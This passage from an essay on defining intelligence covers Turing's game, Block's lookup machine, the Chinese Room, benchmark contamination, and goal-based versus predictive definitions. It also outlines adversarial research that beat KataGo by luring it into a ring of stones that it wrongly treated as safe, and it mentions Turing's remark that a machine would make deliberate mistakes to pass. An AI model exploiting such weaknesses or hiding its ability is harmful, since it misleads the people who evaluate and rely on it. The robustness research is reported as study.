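The more steps the goals have, the more accurate the model must be. If *P* is the true probability of an event, *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is the largest proportion by which the system falls short of the best possible success rate, then the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

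√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, a perfect system with goals of 51 steps gives an error of at most 0.1, and goals of 201 steps reduce this to at most 0.05. A system that achieves only half the best possible success rate gives an error of at most 0.1 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that a system needs no such model if all its goals depend on the immediate result of its next action.

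Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the system can observe its environment completely, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to incomplete observation and random choices, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance rather than a guarantee for every goal, and finds that the system's memory must distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. *What Must Generalist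 Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the theorems of Richens and his colleagues assume that something tells the system its task or situation. A system that has to work this out for itself must hold the relevant knowledge in its memory.

Coping with changed surroundings requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose a red flag always flies when a bridge is closed. A courier can make any delivery in town without knowing whether the flag causes the closure or results from it. If somebody steals the flag, the courier needs to know which is true to tell whether the bridge could still be closed.

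These results show less about a system's inner structure than their titles suggest. Richens and colleagues stress that their proof shows only that the system's choices encode a model, not that the system uses the model to plan. A rulebook with good instructions for enough different deliveries would also satisfy the theorem. Together, its instructions would contain as much information about the town as a fairly accurate map, even if the courier following them had never seen a map. Broad success is therefore good evidence that the system contains knowledge somewhere, but whoever wrote the rulebook may have done the learning.

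### Average success and reliability

Legg and Hutter's formula adds up expected rewards, so it can give the same score to systems that fail in different ways. Suppose two couriers both succeed on 90 per cent of mornings. One has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any morning, regardless of conditions. The other always fails on market days, which are one morning in ten, and never fails otherwise.

Which courier is more useful depends on the job. If a customer can send a second copy of a document on a separate trip, the unlucky courier has a 99 per cent chance of delivering at least one copy, while the market-day courier still fails on market days. If ten deliveries on the same morning must all succeed, the unlucky courier has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) and the market-day courier has a 90 per cent chance. If a competitor can choose the day, the market-day courier will always fail.

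Something similar happened to KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human at Go, a board game in which players surround territory and each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. Human amateurs could beat this new program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring while KataGo continued to treat it as safe. Strong human players learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

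Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first trained the program on positions that people had built to illustrate the trick, the second repeatedly trained it against new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy. A person who understood why the first ring was in danger would probably have recognised the others.

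These defeats hardly affect KataGo's average success against ordinary opponents, so it is still an extraordinarily good player by that standard. But they show that a system with a very high average can still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. Anyone who wants to use a system where others have a reason to make it fail should therefore look at its worst results as well as its average.

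Even without an opponent, requiring greater reliability can greatly shorten the tasks a system can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), this length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true gap may be larger.

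METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rate against the logarithm of task length. If such a curve passes through 50 per cent at 16 hours and 80 per cent at 3 hours, it reaches 95 per cent at about 27 minutes. This is an extrapolation, and the curve may not hold for tasks that short. But it illustrates why a model that sometimes completes two days' work may still be unsuitable for a half-hour job that must not go wrong.

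An average over tasks also doesn't show which kind of courier the model resembles. It might have an even chance of completing each 16-hour task, or it might always complete half of these tasks and never complete the rest. If it has an even chance on each task, three independent attempts give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success, though this is only useful if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts don't help if the model always fails on the same tasks.

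## What separates being intelligent from behaving as if intelligent?

As-if intelligence is behaviour that looks intelligent although the system lacks the ability the behaviour suggests. For example, a model that always completes the same half of its tasks may have seen the answers to those tasks. If it has, people say it only behaves as if it were intelligent.

This charge can mean several things. Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, gives the example of students who solve a mathematics problem by blindly following the procedure they learned in class. Someone who denies that this shows intelligence may have any of three complaints in mind:

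- The success won't carry over. If the teacher changes the problem slightly, the students are lost.
- The intelligence belongs to somebody else, namely whoever invented the procedure.
- The students succeed without understanding what they are doing. When the system is a machine, critics often add that it experiences nothing.

Under a goal-based definition, failing to carry a skill over to new problems counts against intelligence, because students who can solve only one form of a problem have less ability than their marks suggest. The objection that a system's intelligence is borrowed can stand as a claim about who deserves the credit. A lack of experience is not a reason to deny intelligence unless experience changes which actions a system can enable. Understanding is harder to place because it could mean the ability to use a procedure on new problems, which is relevant under this definition,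 or an inner state that makes no difference to what anyone can do, which is not.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

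Turing's imitation game uses typed messages, which hide voices and bodies, so it separates intellectual from physical abilities. The interrogator can also ask about almost anything and follow up on the answers. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which shows whether candidates understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The poet answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet replies that the phrase means a typical one. Somebody who had only memorised the sonnet could hardly have given these answers.

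Geoffrey Jefferson, a British brain surgeon, argued in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks. We normally accept that other people think even though we can't feel their thoughts. This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty. But other people also have brains like ours, so the reply doesn't show that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of thought in a person and in a machine.

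How strongly a machine's behavior suggests intelligence also depends on what its designers were aiming for. *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical AI built to track rats across a city. If it unexpectedly held a humanlike conversation, that would be strong evidence of intelligence. The same conversation would be weaker evidence if the machine had been built to pass the Turing test.

Turing didn't think a machine had to pass his imitation game to be intelligent. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from people, and noted that a person pretending to be a machine would soon fail by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine may even have to hide its ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. He doesn't comment on the error, but later says that a machine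 playing the game would make deliberate mistakes. The game therefore measures success at one goal, being taken for a human, and intelligence is only part of what that requires.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that no test of behaviour could be enough to establish intelligence. He first improved Turing's idea by removing the judges, who may be easy to fool or may recognise an intelligent machine by its style. He considered defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The word "capacity" covers people who are paralysed or don't want to answer, just as "ability" covers a sleeping courier.

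Block then described a machine that has this capacity:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might use the replies that an imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

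The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The player seems brilliant until we learn that the moves are the grandmasters' own.

Block denies that this reasoning makes every machine's intelligence belong to its designers. If engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, its intelligence is its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. This suggests that the rulebook courier is only passing on the writer's thinking if the writer of the book worked out a detour round this particular bridge. If the book instead gives a general method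 for finding detours, and the courier uses it for a bridge the writer had never heard of, some of the thinking happens when the courier applies the method.

Taken literally, a goal-based definition seems to count Block's machine as intelligent, because its replies could help people achieve almost anything. McCarthy's restriction to computation doesn't exclude the machine, since looking something up is a computation. Some people accept this result. In *What is intelligence?*, Vastola (2025) imagines a book that explains how to achieve any possible goal, and thinks it would obviously be intelligent.

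It is better to count the stored conversations as knowledge, which is part of the machine's competence. Any device that can match sentences would do equally well with the same store, so this machine's processing adds hardly anything. This explains why the machine is extremely useful but unimpressive. The drawback is having to draw a line between knowledge and intelligence, when people also rely on stored answers, such as multiplication tables.

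*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. A question about recent events, which the programmers couldn't have foreseen, might reveal this. Block answers that someone who had been on a desert island for 25 years could be intelligent without knowing the news. That is true, but a courier who doesn't know whether the bridge is open today will often fail. To cover such cases, Block extends the stored list to everything a robot might see or hear, arguing that an intelligent being's senses could distinguish only a finite number of inputs. The list would then be enormous, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or more than 10³⁰.

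### Does the size of the table matter?

Even a list of short conversations would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and conversations of 100 words, it needs up to

1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ entries.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²²⁰ entries. Most of these strings of words are nonsense, so the real list is shorter. But it would fit at one conversation per atom only if each word had no more than about six possible choices on average, since 6.3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁰. Block also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If half the words are the judge's, this version still needs up to 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

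Block considers a similar calculation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test, and replies that the size doesn't matter. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible exception is enough to refute it. Similarly, we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we didn't have a better one.

He also suggests ways a similar machine might be physically possible. Matter might be infinitely divisible, so that a small space could hold unlimited information. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, but this hardly helps, since 850¹⁰⁰ is still about 10²⁹³. His best suggestion is that the machine needn't be perfect. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a smaller store combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as they do.

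In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. But he argues that, given some very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, passing the test is still extremely strong evidence that a machine isn't relying on memorised conversations. He also explains why the two sides find each other's views so strange. Critics of the test think of intelligence as like a cold, in which the symptoms are different from the germ that causes them, while its supporters think of it as like fluency in Italian. If someone has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say they were only faking fluency.

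In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorising machine could last. He estimated that speech carries about 16.67 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁶⁷, or about 100,000. The longest test the machine can pass is therefore

seconds = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ 16.67.

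If the machine filled the observable universe and stored one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful, it would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits and last about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

*Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (Hector Levesque, 2009) makes a similar argument about arithmetic. A book listing the answer to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A book that fits in a room and always gives the right answer must therefore contain a method of adding, and anyone who memorises and follows that method has learned to add. The same is true of the courier's rulebook. If any combination of 30 streets might be closed, a book with one page for each combination needs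 2³⁰ pages, more than a billion. A book that fits in a bag and covers every combination must contain general rules.

How the entries get into the table also matters. If people worked out what Aunt Bertha would say in each conversation, they did a vast amount of thinking before the judge arrived. The intelligence behind the conversation then came earlier, so the machine is not an example of intelligent conversation without intelligence.

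Block's argument refutes the view that intelligence is simply the capacity for sensible replies. It is much less relevant to whether a real system is intelligent, because no real system that converses well for an hour can be a lookup table. But the calculations don't rule out Block's combination of stored replies and tricks, so they don't show how much a given system can really do.

### The Chinese Room

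In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) made an argument that applies to any computer program, however sophisticated. He imagined that he was alone in a room with a set of rules in English for handling Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which characters to pass out in response, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he still doesn't understand Chinese. Since he does everything a computer would do in running a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

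The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rules and the notes he makes, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules and work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that two systems would then share one brain. He could give a full answer in Chinese about what the conversation was about by following the rules, even though he couldn't answer the same question in English. His failure to notice any understanding of Chinese therefore doesn't show that there isn't any.

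Another reply is to put the program in a robot, so that its symbols are connected to things it can see and touch. Searle answered that the robot's cameras would only send more symbols into the room. A third suggestion is to have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to the rules, and thought that neither he nor the pipes would understand anything. This argument depends heavily on intuition, because it isn't obvious what a system as complicated as a brain would lack just because it used water.

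Block's and Searle's arguments are easy to confuse. Block objects to a machine that does almost no processing. Shieber notes that Block has argued against Searle's more general claim, which Shieber calls "too woolly to argue against".

Searle's Chinese room argument has little force against a goal-based definition of intelligence. Suppose a Chinese-speaking courier asks the room for the quickest way to an address and gets there on time by following the answer. The room made the same contribution whether or not anything in it understood the question. A computer simulation of someone planning a route produces a usable route, even though, as Searle remarked, a simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down.

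Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the room failed in ways that a speaker wouldn't, that would count against its intelligence, but his argument is about what may be missing even when the ability is complete. Whether something is missing could still matter a great deal, for example in deciding whether the system can suffer.

### Finding cues and memorised answers

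In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, wasn't cheating, and Hans could often answer other people too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans nearly always failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and that he also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Without realizing it, people leaned forward slightly when they expected Hans to start tapping and moved their heads when he reached the right number. Hans was good at reading these movements but couldn't do arithmetic.

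Pfungst removed an unintended cue but left the arithmetic as hard as before, so a horse that could add would have done just as well. The same approach works for machines. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a program that recognised horses in photographs. Many of the horse pictures it was trained on had the same photographer's tag in a corner. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the program classified it as a horse.

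Language contains such cues too. Levesque and others designed a test with questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so recognising the sentence's general shape doesn't help. In *WinoGrande*, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) reported that a language model got 90 per cent of the original questions right. They suspected that associations between words gave away some of the answers, so they wrote a much larger set of questions and filtered out those with such clues. On the new set, the best methods scored between 59 and 79 per cent, depending on the amount of training data, while people scored 94 per cent.

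Another approach is to change a problem's surface details. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny simulated task in which one binary signal determines the right action and another is irrelevant. One system learns to use only the relevant signal, while another memorises the right action for all four combinations. Both get every answer right in training. When the number of irrelevant signals varies between environments, the system that learned the rule succeeds in all of them and the memoriser in only 54 per cent. This is hardly surprising in such a simple task, but it shows that two systems can both score perfectly in training when only one has learned the rule.

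In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on altered versions of school mathematics problems. The models tended to do worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered some models' scores by up to 65 per cent. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. The strongest models' scores fell less. Irrelevant details can also confuse people, so a drop like this is most informative when people take the same test.

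Testers can also write completely new problems. Doing so matters because a model that has memorised part of a test gets too high a score. Suppose that a model can solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar problems but has already seen the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score will be

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, shows how this can happen. A model has to fix an error in a program, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of the benchmark found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

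Familiar problems make models look better than they are, while faulty tests make them look worse. At least 82 of the 500 problems (0.594 × 138) had faulty tests, which leaves 418, or about 84 per cent. A model that scores well above that must have passed many of the faulty tests, even though they reject some correct solutions. It may have done so by luck, or by remembering the original programmer's solution, including details missing from the problem description.

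Inspecting a system's mechanism can show whether it has a general method or has memorised answers, which testing it on new problems can only suggest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got these right and failed on nearly all the others, which suggests memorisation. After much more training, it answered almost all the others correctly too. The researchers found that it represented numbers as rotations round a circle and added them by combining the rotations. This is a method of adding, though very different from the one children learn at school. Nobody can yet give such a complete description of how a large language model works.

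### Are language models only behaving as if they were intelligent?

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one of the closest versions so far of Turing's game for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator spent five minutes messaging a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. The participants were students at a Californian university and people recruited online. The researchers told some of the models to behave like a shy young person who knows internet slang.

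| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time. They would have been right 50 per cent of the time by guessing, so the model seemed more human to them than the people did.

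That is strong evidence of an ability to imitate people in short conversations, but weaker evidence of general intelligence, partly because GPT-4.5's success depended so much on the persona. Playing a shy young person may have helped it avoid questions that would have given it away. Also, almost a quarter of interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person, even though it relies on a few simple tricks, such as picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions.

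Longer and more demanding conversations would be a better test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A system that passes with ordinary users who are happy to chat may still fail with experts who know what to look for. Rapaport therefore thinks it makes more sense to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests, with many judges, than whether it has passed "the" Turing test.

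Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Models that reasoned at length did better than others on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

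Alex Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with an AI model and later described as partly a joke. He pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. He also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could produce. When he asked for a program that prints the moves, rather than a list of the moves, the models did well on a 15-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves.

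The limit on text doesn't explain failures on smaller puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, though eight discs take only 255 moves. But models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones.

Small errors in a long list of moves may be part of the explanation. A puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, regardless of the size of the puzzle, its chance of making no mistake is

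5 discs: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73 per cent

8 discs: 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8 per cent

10 discs: 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003 per cent.

The model's success would then collapse as the puzzles grew, even though it understood the method equally well throughout. It still could not complete the longer puzzles by listing moves, which is a limitation for anyone who needs the list, but most of that limitation disappears if the model can write and run a program. The experiments therefore show that the models were unreliable at long sequences of steps, but not that their reasoning was an illusion. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and METR's later results show models completing much longer tasks.

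In February 2026, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, citing the Turing test result and success in mathematics, science and programming, among other evidence. They say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either, and that it doesn't require a body or goals of one's own. A goal-based definition supports their point about goals, because a retired dispatcher can give intelligent advice without caring about the delivery.

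Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reply that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. A model may give the kind of answer that people have given to similar questions but fail when a question is really new. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) had raised a related worry when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that combine pieces of text without regard to meaning.

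Models must do more than repeat stored text, because even one with a trillion adjustable numbers is far too small to store replies to all the possible 100-word questions. It must have some way of handling questions it has never seen, though this doesn't show how well it handles them, which may differ between programming and planning a delivery. A statistical method can also find a general rule, as the network that learned to add did, so calling models statistical doesn't settle whether they are intelligent. The critics' case is strongest when they point to a problem that people find easy and models still fail after the testers have removed misleading cues and faulty questions.

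## How does the definition compare with its rivals?

People who disagree about whether language models are intelligent often agree about what the models can do but differ over what "intelligent" means. To settle the dispute, they need to tell better definitions from worse ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to do this in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

### Carnap's four tests

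Carnap wanted to replace the vague everyday concept of probability with an exact one that scientists could use. He thought that no replacement could be simply right or wrong, because the everyday concept is too vague to decide the matter, but that some are more satisfactory than others. He used four tests:

- Similarity: the new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one.
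- Exactness: the rules for using it should be precise.
- Fruitfulness: it should help scientists to state general laws.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three tests allow.

These tests can conflict. People once called whales fish, but zoologists don't. Their concept of a fish is less similar to the old one but more fruitful, because they can say much more about all fish when whales are excluded.

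In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) applies the tests to definitions of intelligence. To pass the similarity test, a definition must cover ordinary people, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude programs that merely sort lists or do arithmetic. To be exact, it mustn't rely on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". Wang considers a definition fruitful if it guides AI researchers in deciding what to build. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen uses the same tests but wants a definition for comparing people with AI systems, so he judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test for intelligence and whether the results predict performance outside the test.

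Each of them concludes that his own definition is best. Wang points out that researchers weigh the four tests differently, so this isn't necessarily bias. But because the weightings differ, the tests are more useful for finding a definition's weaknesses than for deciding which definition is best.

Chen finds Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition simple but too broad. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure, cope with many environments without seeming intelligent. This is a fair objection to the definition as worded, but McCarthy restricts intelligence to computation, which excludes the tardigrade's toughness. Chen also objects that nobody can test a system in every environment, but a stated sample of environments is enough for most comparisons.

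### Intelligence as whatever the tests measure

The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point that psychologists might extend through further observation.

Boring's definition is exact, and it has been fruitful when applied to people, since test scores help to predict results at school. It does badly on similarity, because a baby, a cat or an adult who can't read has no score and so no intelligence on this definition. Average scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, and many researchers doubt that people have become that much more intelligent. Chen argues that the definition is also less simple than it looks, because a score is a weighted average of several subtests, adjusted to other people's results.

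IQ scores are hard to apply to AI because they show how far somebody is from the human average. If a model's score rises from 50 to 55, it is unclear whether it has improved a little or a lot. Developers can also train a model on puzzles like those in the test. Under a goal-based definition, solving a puzzle is one goal among many, and an intelligence test is a small sample of environments. The sample works well for people because those who do well on it tend to do well elsewhere.

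### The general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Scores on different mental tests also nearly always correlate positively. Spearman explained this by a general factor, *g*, which affects every test to some extent. If *g* is the only thing that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with *g*. For example, two tests that correlate with *g* at 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

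Statisticians can calculate a general factor from any set of positively correlated tests, but this doesn't prove that people have one general ability. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent abilities would produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 of these, all equally important, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6, although no single ability affects every test.

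A general factor also appears across AI models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found positive correlations and a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing gains from extra size. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that three factors described the differences among 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

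A general factor across models helps predict results, since a model that beats another on several tests will probably beat it on the next one. It is weaker evidence of what happens inside a model, because a company that spends more on training usually improves its model at many things at once, so scores would correlate even if the model learned each skill separately. Many public models are also modified versions of a few originals, so 591 models are weaker evidence than 591 unrelated ones would be.

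The factor also describes only differences between models. If every model forgets yesterday's conversation, they all score zero on a test of remembering it, and a test on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with other tests. The general factor could therefore be strong even though every model lacked that ability. A factor found among people also may not carry over to machines. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to reason well, but a pocket calculator is quicker than any of them and can't reason about anything else.

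### Novel goals

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose a definition close to a goal-based one. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and cognition, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. To measure this capacity, they require a standard task that is new to the test-taker and has answers that experts agree on.

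"Maximal capacity" separates what people can do from what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai report a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. The word "ability" already makes this distinction, as with the sleeping courier. The requirement of novelty adds a further distinction, between intelligence and the achievement and expertise that people gain through study and practice. Gignac and Szodorai criticise Legg and Hutter for leaving novelty out, although Legg and Hutter say that intelligence deals with possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated".

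Novelty improves similarity, because people are more impressed by a courier who gets round a closed bridge for the first time than by one who does it every week. But it seems wrong to require a novel goal rather than a novel problem. A courier who takes a parcel to the usual address after a flood faces a new problem even though the goal is old, whereas a new goal, such as delivering to the house next door to the last one, may pose hardly any problem. Gignac and Szodorai often describe the novelty as belonging to the problem themselves.

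A definition that requires novel problems is less exact than it looks, since novelty comes in degrees and depends on who is acting. Planning the same detour would show intelligence in a newcomer and expertise in a veteran. With a language model, it is hard to say whether a problem is new, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Under a goal-based definition, unfamiliar problems can be the best evidence of ability without novelty being part of what intelligence is. If novelty were part of it, the veteran would show no intelligence by carefully planning the detour again, even though they could have worked it out without having seen it before.

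### Intelligence as accurate prediction

Another group of definitions leaves out goals and equates intelligence with accurate beliefs or predictions. Chen thinks these are better than the other existing definitions he considers. Predictions are usually easy to check, and prediction helps explain how intelligence works, since a system that can't foresee the results of its actions can only choose at random.

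Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a forecaster. If a bridge is closed on one morning in 100, a forecaster who always says "open" is right 99 per cent of the time but useless, because the forecast never changes. A second forecaster who predicts every closure but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other mornings is right only about 95 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95). Yet if the detour takes ten minutes, a courier with ten minutes to spare can deliver every parcel on time by following the second forecaster, but not by following the first. Anyone who defines intelligence as prediction has to say which predictions matter, and some usually matter more because they help with something people want to do.

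The hardest case for a goal-based definition is an observer who models the world perfectly and wants nothing, such as someone in a tower who knows what would happen in the town whatever anybody did. If intelligence is accurate belief, nobody could be more intelligent than this observer. But the observer has no intelligence if intelligence is success in reaching one's own goals, because they have no goals to reach.

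The word "enable" leads to a more sensible answer. A courier guessing which of two bridges is open has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If the courier can ask the observer, the chance rises to 100 per cent, so the observer contributes 0.5. The observer's knowledge would help with almost any goal anyone in the town might have, so the observer is highly intelligent on this definition too. An observer with no wish to answer still has the ability to enable actions, provided that the only thing missing is a way to read out the answers.

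But a more ordinary forecaster may need a planner's help. Suppose a journey has 30 junctions with two ways to turn at each, which makes more than a billion (2³⁰) possible routes. A forecaster who can only say whether a given route will work is little help to someone who has to find one, since checking a route every second would take up to 34 years. Asking at each junction, "If I turn left here, can I still arrive by noon?" would take only 30 questions, but to answer them the forecaster has to know whether any of the remaining routes works, which is most of the planning. So when good options are easy to check but hard to find, a forecaster can predict well and still be poor at enabling action.

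Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, also argues that having a model of the world isn't enough for intelligence. He gives the example of gases and liquids, which pursue no goals but have physical laws that he calls "models of a sort". This example is weak, because obeying a law is different from having a model of it. A falling stone obeys the law of gravity without predicting where anything will land.

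Chen combines the two ideas by defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. This definition distinguishes between two people who both foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella. As evidence, Chen notes that people often praise intelligence by saying what would have happened otherwise, as in "if she hadn't done that, we would have lost everything". Such praise fits a goal-based definition just as well, because an action's contribution to a goal is measured against an alternative.

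The two definitions differ on AI and on the observer in the tower, who gains nothing and values nobody else's gain. Chen concludes that the AI agents in wide commercial use aren't intelligent, partly because they have no concept of their own benefit. Under a goal-based definition, a system that plans well for its users is intelligent whether or not it benefits. That seems closer to ordinary use, because people still call a doctor intelligent if she gains nothing from a correct diagnosis.

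### Adapting with too little knowledge

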